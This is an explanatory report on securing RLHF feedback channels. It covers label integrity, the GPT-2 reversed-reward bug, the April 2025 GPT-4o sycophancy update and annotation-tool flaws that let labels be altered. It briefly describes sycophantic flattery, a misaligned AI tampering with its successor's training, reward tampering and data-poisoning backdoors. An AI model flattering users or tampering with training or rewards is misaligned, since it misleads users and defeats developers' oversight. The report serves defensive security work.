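# Securing the channels that carry human feedback to AI models

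## How a human judgment reaches a model

Companies train AI assistants in stages. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which makes it fluent but not much use as an assistant. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of its answers. The best-known method for using such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which response they would prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce responses that the second one scores highly.

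A rater is anyone who compares, scores or writes responses used to train a model, whether an employee, a contractor or an ordinary user. Many raters work through data vendors such as Mercor and Scale AI, which recruit them and sell their work to AI developers. A rater's decision passes through an input device, annotation software, logs, databases and an export file before it reaches a training run. The feedback channel includes all of these, as well as the screen on which the rater reads the responses. If a judgment changes anywhere in the channel, training goes ahead as usual on a judgment the rater never made.

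### From two responses to one label

Suppose a prompt asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. The developer runs its model on it twice and gets two different responses, because the model generates text partly at random. Response A warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, while Response B says a low dose is fine. So far everything has happened on the developer's own machines, which can log the prompt, both responses, the time and the exact model version.

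In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that developers want judgments on responses from the current family of models, because different models write differently and comparisons of another model's answers are less useful for training. A developer therefore can't buy one large stock of judgments and keep reusing it. The channel has to stay open to carry new judgments for each new model.

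Prompts come from several sources. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation of six model families. OpenAI took most of its prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, from customers who had typed them into an online test page. The raters for Anthropic's early assistant wrote their own prompts, so they helped determine the topics as well as the judgments.

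Next, an annotation page shows A and B to a rater. The developer may run this page, or the vendor may run it and fetch responses from the developer's servers. OpenAI's page for InstructGPT showed the rater four to nine responses. The rater scored each from 1 to 7, marked problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked them all. Anthropic used a chat window that showed the rater two replies at each turn and continued the conversation from the one the rater picked.

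That design affects what a rater could notice. If faulty software swapped the choice before the next turn, the chat would continue from the reply the rater had just turned down, and an attentive person might well spot it. If the swap happened later, in a database, the rater would see no sign of it.

Our rater reads both responses and picks A. The rater may also have to say how much better A is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one, and notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before they train a reward model on it. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one the rater preferred. The label records only that preference, so both responses could be poor, or both correct.

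When the rater presses "submit", the record goes to a server, normally the vendor's if the vendor runs the page. The record contains at least the prompt, the two responses and the label, and may also include the rater's account, the time spent, and the version of the instructions in force that day. Developers and vendors rarely publish how much of this vendors keep, how long they keep it, or who can edit it afterwards.

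### Checking, delivery and filtering

Organisers of rating work usually check quality by measuring agreement between raters who judged the same item, or by including "gold standard" tasks to which they already have the answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes collecting comparisons from ordinary users of language models, lists both checks. When quality falls too low, the organisers retrain raters or throw data out. But a preference often has no true answer to check against.

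Developers have differed widely in how strictly they check raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and screened them partly on how well they agreed with its own researchers. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic's 2022 team wrote that it did not filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, and hoped for diversity instead. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats how to check raters as an open design question, including whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers.

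All of these checks evaluate the rater. A wrong answer on a known-answer task counts against the rater, even if the rater answered correctly and something altered the answer on the way. On ordinary tasks, a small share of altered labels would look much like the expected disagreement among raters.

The vendor then exports the records and sends them to the developer. According to Lambert, a typical contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The early batches are used for calibration, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. The two sides agree on detailed instructions beforehand, but the vendor manages the workforce. Lambert reports that vendors have repeatedly delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. The contract determines what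 the developer receives besides the labels, such as rater identities, timings, and edit histories.

Once the file arrives, the developer filters it. OpenAI dropped ties, and Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the rater had expressed only the weakest degree of preference. Such filters can change the overall verdict substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority's view of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They were studying whether raters hold the preferences they report, not tampering, but their result implies that someone who controls the filter can shift the outcome without changing any labels. A log of individual labels would not show this unless the developer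 also kept the filtering rules and the rejected records.

### Turning labels into scores

The developer now trains a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict how good a response is. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score. The training data contains no correct score for response A, because the rater only said that A was better than B.

The bridge from comparisons to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one option beating another depends on the difference between their strengths. In reward modelling this leads to a loss, a measure of error that training tries to make small:

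loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r(chosen) is the reward model's score for the response labelled as preferred, and r(rejected) is its score for the other one. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where σ is the Greek letter sigma and e is about 2.718, turns the difference r(chosen) − r(rejected) into a number between 0 and 1. This number can be read as the predicted probability that a rater prefers the chosen response. If the two scores are equal, it is 0.5. The natural logarithm, log, of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss is close to zero when the reward model gave a high probability to the label it received, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

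Suppose the reward model gives the warning about bleeding (A) a score of 1.2 and the reassurance (B) a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(0.8) = 0.69, or 69%. The rater did prefer A, so the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Training then raises A's score slightly and lowers B's.

If something reverses the label in transit, the record has B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one. The gap in the formula becomes 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, the probability σ(−0.8) is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training then raises the score of the reassurance and lowers the score of the warning.

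The reversed label also pushes the scores harder. The push on each score equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the label, so it is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 for the correct label and 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 for the reversed one, more than twice as much. Labels that contradict what the reward model has already learned produce the biggest corrections, which is desirable when the labels are honest.

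The developer cannot reliably catch the reversed label by its high loss. A prediction of 69% for A is also a prediction that 31 raters in 100 would choose B, and each of those honest labels would produce the same loss of 1.17. To tell an altered judgment from an unusual one, someone has to check the records of how it was transmitted.

A single reversed label does little damage, since a reward model learns from many pairs. Random reversals mostly narrow the gaps between scores. If 69% of raters prefer warnings to reassurance across many similar pairs, and one label in ten flips at random, the share of labels favouring warnings falls to about 65%. The score gap that fits the data shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.63, but warnings still score higher. Reversals concentrated on one topic can do more damage, because there may be too few honest labels on that topic to outweigh them.

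Altering a single record can do somewhat more damage when the record is a ranking. OpenAI split each InstructGPT ranking into all its possible pairs, so a ranking of four responses yielded up to six pairs and a ranking of nine up to 36. One altered ranking can therefore put a few dozen wrong pairs into the training set.

Even with a perfect channel, the reward model only approximates human preferences. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture accompanying the same textbook as Lambert's chapter, points out that people's preferences drift while they work, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences also have several dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one number. Because honest labels are already quite noisy, false ones are harder to detect.

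### From scores to a changed model

In the reinforcement learning step, the developer uses prompts that have no human answers. The model writes a response to each one, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in early work usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the model slightly so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version makes the model less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well. This cycle repeats many times. The developer controls all of it and can keep the prompts, the scores and copies of both models.

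Raters need not see any of the responses in this step, because the reward model scores them instead. This is how the method saves rater effort, but it also lets errors spread. If a reward model had learned from reversed labels to favour reassurance about warfarin, it might well reward reassurance about other drugs, on prompts that no rater ever judged.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For each pair, training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss has the same form as the one above, but replaces the score r with a measure of how much more probable the response has become since training began. Chalkidis notes that Meta and Alibaba, which make the Llama and Qwen models, moved to this simpler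 process in 2024, though developers may still train reward models to filter data or produce more of it.

With DPO, a reversed label affects the language model directly. There is no separate reward model that the developer could test on a few hundred pairs with well-established answers before using it in training.

### Ratings, written answers, rubrics and thumbs

Comparisons are the standard form of feedback, but judgments also reach models in other forms, which take somewhat different routes through the channel.

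A rater can score a single response, say from 1 to 5. Lambert describes how developers turn such ratings into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Software computes the training labels for these pairs from the ratings, so anyone verifying a label needs both the original ratings and the code.

Experts such as doctors or programmers also write good responses for the model to imitate, with no comparison involved. A change to one of these responses goes directly into the training text, but a reviewer can read the text and judge whether it makes sense. A reviewer can't detect a reversed preference label this way, because the label is a single bit and both values are plausible.

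A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a task, such as "mentions the risk of bleeding" or "tells the user to ask a pharmacist". An expert writes the criteria once, and then a model usually grades responses against them. Although the expert writes little, altering a single criterion would affect every response graded with it.

Users' thumbs up or down come in through the product itself, without a vendor, instructions or screening. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, states that when a user reports feedback through the thumbs or feedback buttons, the company may use the chat in training, within its terms and the law. Other companies' practice is less clear. Some applications show users two responses and ask which is better, and Lambert writes that it depends on the application whether the answers are used to train future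 models or only to compare existing ones. A thumbs up or down rates one response without showing what would have been better, so developers who want to use it directly need training methods that work with ratings of single responses.

### How much people still do

AI models now do much of the judging themselves. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a developer gives a model written principles and has it choose the better response or write a better one. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead. Chalkidis found in the documentation of Meta's and Alibaba's 2024 models that most of the data used for this stage of training was already model-generated. Lambert says that many teams new to RLHF skip human data entirely because of the cost and trouble.

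People are still involved, however. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that it works with data platforms whose workers do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and that the other main use of human labour is writing prompts and difficult tasks. The exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert.

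Human and model judgments have also become harder to separate. Under the published protocol for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on collecting preference data for reward models, annotators could consult a search engine or leading language models while they worked. For pairs with a more objective answer, a language model checked the material in batches beforehand, though the annotator still generally read the response. The team discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide. A label from such a process is attributed to a person, but a good part of its content may come from a model, and only a record of the tools used would show how much.

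### What developers publish about it

AI companies disclose very little about how they collect and use human feedback, and less than they used to. Chalkidis graded the documentation of each model in six families on a scale from 0 to 4 and found detailed accounts only in early projects by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Later documents concentrate on test results and new abilities. Those for Claude 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, do not explain whether or how the companies used human-collected data. Among the developers of the six families, only Anthropic has released its human preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from 2022. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

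*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 31% on the twelve indicators that concern how a company acquires its data. Google scored 33% on these, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8% (one indicator of the twelve). IBM scored 100%, so a company can disclose this much if it wants to.

Under new laws, companies have so far disclosed categories of training data rather than details. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed the disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic made under a California statute on training data. Both companies name broad types of data, including data from users or human evaluators, but neither identifies a specific dataset. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 follows a form with headings for crawled, licensed, user and synthetic data. The form has no heading for the work of paid raters, and preference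 data appears only in a list of the kinds of text and images in the corpus, without a quantity.

The questions outsiders ask leave the same gap. Three of Wan and colleagues' twelve indicators deal with human-generated data: its main sources, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Chalkidis examined the documentation with ten questions about objectives, hiring, prompts, filtering and use. Neither list covers how a company stores a judgment, who can change it, or how anyone would detect a change. A developer could answer every question on both lists without disclosing anything about whether the label in the training set is the one the rater chose.

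## What counts as corrupted feedback

The reversed warfarin label is an easy case because the rater chose the warning and the training set records the reassurance as the winner. A bad label can also enter training without anyone altering a database, for example when a rater misreads a response, lends out an account, takes a bribe, or sees only half of the text. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to check four properties separately.

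A record has integrity if any changes made since the rater submitted it were authorised and logged. It is authentic if it comes from the person it names. Display fidelity means the rater saw the model's complete, unaltered output. Accuracy means the rater's original judgment is a good guide to what the developer wanted to know, such as which answer about ibuprofen is better.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold:

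| What happens | What fails | Why the rest holds |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software reverses the label after the rater submits it | Integrity | The right person read both responses in full and judged them well |
| A friend logs in to the rater's account and does the work carefully | Authenticity | The friend saw the full text and chose well, and nothing changed the label |
| The page cuts off the end of response B, and the rater picks A, which is better anyway | Display fidelity | The named rater made the right choice, and it arrived unchanged |
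| The rater misreads response A and picks B | Accuracy | The named rater had the full text, and the label arrived as submitted |

One failure often causes another. If the missing lines of B had made it the better answer, the rater would have chosen wrongly through no fault of their own.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity*. The one taken from US law includes authenticity, while several others cover only unauthorised changes. Separating integrity from authenticity is useful here because a checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) can show that nobody has altered a label, but it can't show who entered it.

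A valid signature also doesn't show what was on the rater's screen. Designers of digital signatures have long known this problem as "what you see is what you sign". A signature proves little if the signer's computer displayed a different document. To address this, feedback software would have to keep a copy of what it displayed as well as what the rater clicked.

Raters mostly don't notice such problems themselves. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to pick the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice on a new page. On a fifth of the trials, that page presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants caught only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One of them praised the swapped text as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

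Showing both responses on the justification page, instead of only one, might have helped. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a rater would notice a chat continuing from the wrong reply, as could happen with Anthropic's early annotation page. It also suggests that asking raters to confirm their labels afterwards is a weak integrity check.

### How this differs from confidentiality

Much of the security work on AI protects confidentiality, which means keeping information from people not authorized to see it. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that confidentiality is getting more attention, notably through a RAND report on preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies also work hard to keep their services running, because outages immediately cost them money. Banerjee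 and Aarne argue that integrity has no comparable framework, though they don't support this reading of the field with figures on budgets or staff.

Keeping feedback confidential is a separate aim from keeping it accurate. A thief who copies a vendor's database learns what raters preferred, but every label in it may still be correct. Anthropic's 2022 comparisons are public, which doesn't make them less accurate. Encrypting a reversed label keeps it secret but doesn't correct it. The two aims sometimes conflict. For example, replacing raters' names with codes protects their privacy but makes it harder for a developer to establish who did the work.

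### Mistakes, bribes, chatbots and exports

A tired rater who misses the word "not" and picks the wrong answer gives inaccurate feedback, but nobody has tampered with it. Errors and disagreements of this kind are common. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports how often people agreed when choosing the best of four texts, where random guessing would produce 25% agreement. Two of the paper's authors agreed on about 60% of items. Two hired labelers, or an author and a labeler, agreed on 38% to 46%, depending on the task.

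Some of these answers may not express an opinion at all. Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no information about what a person values, to genuine preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels also shift with the rater's state during the work, which might bias one person's errors in a consistent direction. It is sensible to call all this inaccuracy and reserve "corrupted" for cases where something broke one of the other three properties, or where the rater lied.

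The distinction matters to an investigator, but a false label has the same effect on training whatever its cause. Standard tests also detect both kinds poorly. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons after swapping a random share of the labels. With 10% swapped, a reward model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. For a small model, the gap halved once about 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger one, once about 33% were. Swaps on close pairs did far more damage than the same number on clear-cut pairs. People presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so honest errors can be especially damaging too.

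A bribed rater is harder to classify. The rater reads both responses in full and submits a false label from their own account, and the label reaches the training run unchanged, so integrity, authenticity and display fidelity all hold. The feedback is still corrupt because the label does not reflect the rater's real judgment. Even a perfect log would show only that the rater submitted the label, so evidence of the corruption has to come from elsewhere, such as the payment or other people's judgments of the same pair.

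When a rater pastes in a chatbot's answer, the record is authentic only in the narrow sense that the account holder submitted it. The developer paid for a person's judgment and received a model's. Whether this makes the record inauthentic depends on what it is presented as. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* protocol allowed annotators to consult language models, so a label made with such help is accurately presented. If the rules forbid such help, the same label is attributed to someone who never made the judgment.

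A verdict that a rater pastes from a chatbot may well be right, but models make different errors from people. When Wu put explicit social pressure on thirteen models that had just compared two responses, the median model abandoned its choice in 91% of trials. A pasted verdict may therefore depend heavily on how the rater asked the question.

A label that changes during export is an integrity failure if an intruder changed it, but export software also routinely alters records on purpose, for example by reducing an eight-point scale to a binary choice. Ordinary processing can also introduce errors, as it did in UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset in which a language model supplied the feedback. Argilla, a maker of annotation tools, sorted the examples by score, read some of them, and found responses that had both a scathing written critique and the top score of 10. It reported a bug and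 narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

The dataset's creators had authorised the processing, but not those results. One definition of integrity in the NIST glossary requires that data change only in a "specified and authorized manner", so an export that runs with permission but changes the data in a way nobody specified breaks integrity.

Argilla later built a new version of the dataset from a different set of ratings, and the preferred response changed in about half of the cases. Wu attributes that change to the bug, but Argilla attributes it to the switch to a different kind of score, so the bug may explain only a small part of it.

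Exporting feedback can affect which response is labelled as better, even when the export is correct. UltraFeedback scores responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and a popular version reduces these scores to one chosen and one rejected response. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when the more helpful response is the less safe one, this step has to choose between them. This does not violate the feedback's integrity, since the step is authorised and works as intended.

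### The reversed sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 work

OpenAI has published accounts of two of its own failures that involved no attacker. The first happened during a 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, who were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Labelers working through Scale AI saw the start of a passage with four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive.

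A reward model learned from these choices, and training then aimed to make the following quantity as large as possible:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The second term penalizes moving away from the original model, and β sets the penalty's strength.

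Then a refactor, which should restructure code without changing its behaviour, flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Neither account gives the faulty formula. The most natural reading is that reversing the whole of R would have turned the penalty into a bonus for strange text, and the extra flip turned it back into a penalty, leaving −r − β log(π / ρ). Training then favoured fluent English with the lowest possible score.

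Following their instructions, raters gave the lowest scores to explicit text. The model soon produced only explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

Neither account suggests that the labels were faulty. The labelers had followed the instructions, and a comparison of the stored labels with the submitted ones would have found no difference. The error came later, in the arithmetic. Feedback therefore has to stay intact until it changes the model, and a check that stops at the database will miss errors like this one.

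Reversing every judgment differs from adding noise. When Wu swapped half of all labels at random, using the resulting reward model to select responses worked no better than picking them at random. Reversing every judgment preserves the information in the labels but inverts the preferences, so the more careful the labelers are, the more reliably the model learns to produce what they disliked most.

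OpenAI suggested a remedy based on the Andon cord, which lets workers on Toyota's assembly lines stop production. With an equivalent, any labeler could have halted the run. This only works if labelers see text from the model in training. In some experiments they did, but in others they saw only the original model's text and would have seen nothing wrong.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The second failure reached the public through an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared to pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something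 was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared, so the ratings are a likely but unproven contributor.

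Neither of OpenAI's two posts mentions altered or fake ratings. As far as anyone has reported, real users saw real responses, pressed the buttons themselves, and had their clicks recorded correctly. But a thumbs up shows that someone liked an answer at that moment, which is only a rough guide to whether the answer was good for them. The first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The feedback was not corrupted under the definition above, but it was a poor measure of what OpenAI used it to judge.

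The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model and comparing the results with those for the old one. The measures included thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had rewarded the model partly for earning thumbs up, so it was likely to earn them in the test.

Ziegler and colleagues had run into the same difficulty six years earlier. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of labelers whose judgments had trained it. In their summarisation experiments, labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts in one dataset and 84% of articles in another. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the human summaries were better.

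In 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it launched the model because users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour, even when A/B test results look good.

### Who might do it deliberately

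Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker who might secretly alter an AI system: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They consider states the most likely, because states have money, skilled teams, a stock of undisclosed software flaws and a history of sabotaging industrial equipment. States may break in from outside or recruit someone who already has access. The main restraint on them is the diplomatic consequences of getting caught.

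The next group, insiders, is moderately likely to attack. They know the systems and the gaps in monitoring, but they risk prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as legitimate business. Junior engineers may have less authority, but they work directly with the training data.

According to the report, terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try, though less likely to succeed, and would probably plant material in public datasets. That makes them a minor concern for a channel that is mostly private.

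A misaligned AI agent, meaning a model that has developed goals its developers did not intend, might tamper with the training of its successor. Companies that use models to write training code give it the opportunity. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time probably lacked the ability to do this, but expected that to change soon. Companies have since released considerably more capable models, so the assessment that models lack the ability is quickly becoming outdated. Reward tampering, in which a model interferes with its own reward, raises a similar concern.

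These rankings reflect the authors' judgment rather than a count of incidents. The one real case of poisoned training data they cite doesn't fit any of the four groups. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, placed text in public code repositories, and it ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

The list also needs some adjustment for human feedback. The report describes insiders as employees with legitimate access, but raters and vendor staff also have legitimate access to the feedback channel, and the developer may neither hire nor manage them. Outside intruders don't have to work for a state. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals and other financially motivated groups because ransomware and theft pay better than altering a model. That is reasonable for attackers choosing a target, but someone who breaks into a vendor to steal data may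 end up able to change it as well.

Raters who earn more by working faster also have a reason to submit careless or machine-written judgments, even if they don't care what the model learns. OpenAI saw a mild form of this in 2019, when it concluded that labelers wanted to work as quickly as possible and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied the source. The model learned to copy, although nobody was trying to influence it.

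### Do developers vet feedback less than web text?

Banerjee and Aarne also argue that developers probably vet post-training data, which includes written examples and preference pairs, less rigorously than the web text used in the first stage of training. Most post-training data comes from private sources, they reason, so an attacker needs inside access. Companies know that outsiders try to poison public web pages, but may underestimate the risk from insiders. An insider can also study the filters and prepare data that will pass them. The report presents its conclusion about vetting only as likely and cites no evidence for it.

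The point about private sources holds for most paid work, provided that "inside" includes vendors and their raters, but not for feedback from users. Banerjee and Aarne concede in a footnote that outsiders could game thumbs-up ratings without internal access, and OpenAI used such ratings to train its April 2025 update to a very widely used model. Some preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, are entirely public.

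Companies know that web text can be poisoned. Anthropic's researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But companies may not be filtering such text out, and Banerjee and Aarne themselves describe the auditing of training data as significantly underdeveloped. Web text may therefore be a low standard for comparison.

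Companies don't disclose who can alter feedback records, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the controls are strict or lax, or whether companies underestimate the risk from insiders.

There is some evidence against the conclusion itself. In the 2019 project, Scale AI used tasks with known answers to estimate how reliable each labeler was, and removed those who did badly. For 5% of the queries, five different people gave answers, and two of the researchers later labeled 100 of those queries. No company could have people examine trillions of words of web text that closely. But Ziegler and colleagues report that they often discovered drops in data quality only after training had finished. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels.

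Such checks evaluate the rater rather than the record, so human feedback may well get more quality control per item than web text but very little checking for tampering. Showing that it gets less vetting overall than web text would require comparing one developer's filters and rejection records for both kinds of data. Banerjee and Aarne cite no such comparison.

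## Flaws in annotation software and break-ins at data vendors

To change a label after a rater has submitted it, someone needs write access to the system that stores it. Advisories for annotation tools describe several flaws that could have given people that access. In March 2026, intruders also had access for up to a week to some systems at Mercor, a data vendor that has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. There is no publicly documented case of an intruder altering human feedback that was then used to train a model. Published reports from companies and researchers cover ways to get into these systems and the data that intruders copied.

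### Why an annotation website is a sensitive target

An annotation website shows raters text that its operators did not write, including model responses, users' prompts, uploaded files and customers' instructions. Some of this text contains code, since raters also judge programs and web pages. If the site puts the text into a page without neutralising it first, the browser can run part of it as the site's own code. Security engineers call this flaw cross-site scripting. In the stored form, the malicious text sits in the site's database and runs whenever someone opens the affected page. In the reflected form, the victim has to open a link that the attacker prepared.

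The site also keeps many people logged in at once, and people viewing the same page may have very different permissions. A rater may only be able to answer tasks, while a project manager can edit instructions, export data and add users. After a login, the browser holds a token that stands in for the password, so code running in the page can act with that person's permissions. Text typed by a rater could run as code in a manager's browser, with the manager's permissions.

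A company can't make an annotation site read-only, as it could an archive, because hundreds of people enter judgments there all day. If a hostile script submits a label, the request looks like a normal one from a logged-in rater, and the server stores the label under that rater's name. An investigator who later found the bad label might well blame the rater. A script can also change what the page displays, so the rater might honestly judge a response that the model never produced.

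### Flaws in Label Studio

Label Studio is a popular open-source tool for labelling text, images and other data. Publicly disclosed flaws in such software usually get a catalogue number beginning with CVE and a severity score from 0 to 10. AI developers rarely disclose which software their raters use, so Label Studio's flaws show what can go wrong in an annotation tool but aren't evidence that a particular AI company was affected.

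In February 2025 a reflected cross-site scripting flaw in Label Studio became public. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-25296* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the attacker needed no account, but a victim had to open a prepared link. The attacker's code could then steal data or take over the victim's session. Label Studio had a policy restricting which scripts a browser should run, but it was set to report violations without blocking them. Three months later, another scripting flaw, CVE-2025-47783, turned up in the same feature. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-124* (2025) lists "unauthorized actions on behalf of the user" among the flaw's possible effects, and submitting a label is one such action.

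CVE-2026-22033, a stored cross-site scripting flaw from January 2026, let anyone with an account save a script in their own settings that ran in other users' browsers and could lead to a full takeover of those users' accounts. Its severity scores differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22033* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 5.4 under version 3 of the scoring system and 8.6 under version 4. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22033* (2026), from the software-development platform's advisory database, lists 8.1, assuming that an attacker could both read and alter a great deal.

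The vulnerability entries for Label Studio also leave it unclear which release fixes this flaw, so a team running the tool could not tell from them whether upgrading was enough. GitLab's entry links to a change in Label Studio's code, but as of 20 May 2026 it listed no solution. INCIBE and GitLab give 1.22.0 as the last affected version, but *label-studio@1.23.0 vulnerabilities*, a list from the security company Snyk, includes what appears to be the same flaw in the next version.

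The flaw that affects labels most directly, CVE-2026-76073, became public in August 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-76073* (2026), Label Studio checked that a user had logged in, but not that the annotation belonged to the user's organisation. Anyone with an account could therefore read, change or delete the annotations of other organisations on the same installation, without needing a script or a careless victim. CraftedSignal's *IDOR Vulnerability in Label Studio Annotation API* (2026), an alert for security teams, warned that such changes could poison machine-learning pipelines. It had no patched version to recommend, so it advised operators to let in only trusted users and to watch their logs for unusual activity.

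CraftedSignal also reports that the flaw is not in the catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. This is only mildly reassuring, because altered labels don't draw attention the way an outage or a ransom note does, and few people would look for them.

Adding the missing organisation check might not be enough either. According to OSV, Label Studio gives every logged-in account permission to view, change and delete annotations. If that is right, a rater could still alter the labels of a colleague in the same organisation after that fix, without having to break in.

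The overall severity score is a poor guide to whether labels are at risk, because it combines separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. OSV's *CVE-2026-85211* describes a flaw that exposed files belonging to other organisations. It scores 8.3, with a high rating for confidentiality and none for integrity. OSV's *CVE-2026-85179* describes a flaw that let logged-in users send annotation data out of the system and reach internal services. It scores 8.4, with a low rating for integrity. CVE-2026-76073 scores only slightly higher, at 8.7, but it has a high rating for integrity and is the only one of the three that let people rewrite labels directly.

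An earlier flaw in Label Studio allowed an ordinary user of versions before 1.8.2 to become a super administrator, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-43791* (2023). A super administrator could change labels without exploiting any of the later flaws.

### Other annotation tools and logs of model conversations

CVAT is an open-source tool for annotating images and video. It is used more for computer vision than for rating chatbots, but it has the same mix of outside content, shared pages and stored labels, and it has had similar flaws.

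Two of the flaws involved the annotation guide, which every rater has a reason to open because it holds the instructions for a task. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44369* (2026), someone who could edit a guide could add code that ran with the privileges of anyone who opened it. CVAT's developers fixed this in May 2026. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-65986* (2026) reported that files attached to guides could also run code in a reader's browser. Version 2.67.0 fixed that flaw.

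Other flaws gave users more access than their role allowed. *CVE-2026-23526*, from Croatia's national computer emergency team, CERT.hr, describes how users with staff status could make themselves superusers in every version from 1.0.0 to 2.54.0. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-23516* describes how a maliciously crafted label in a project could temporarily give its creator the same access as anyone who viewed or edited the label.

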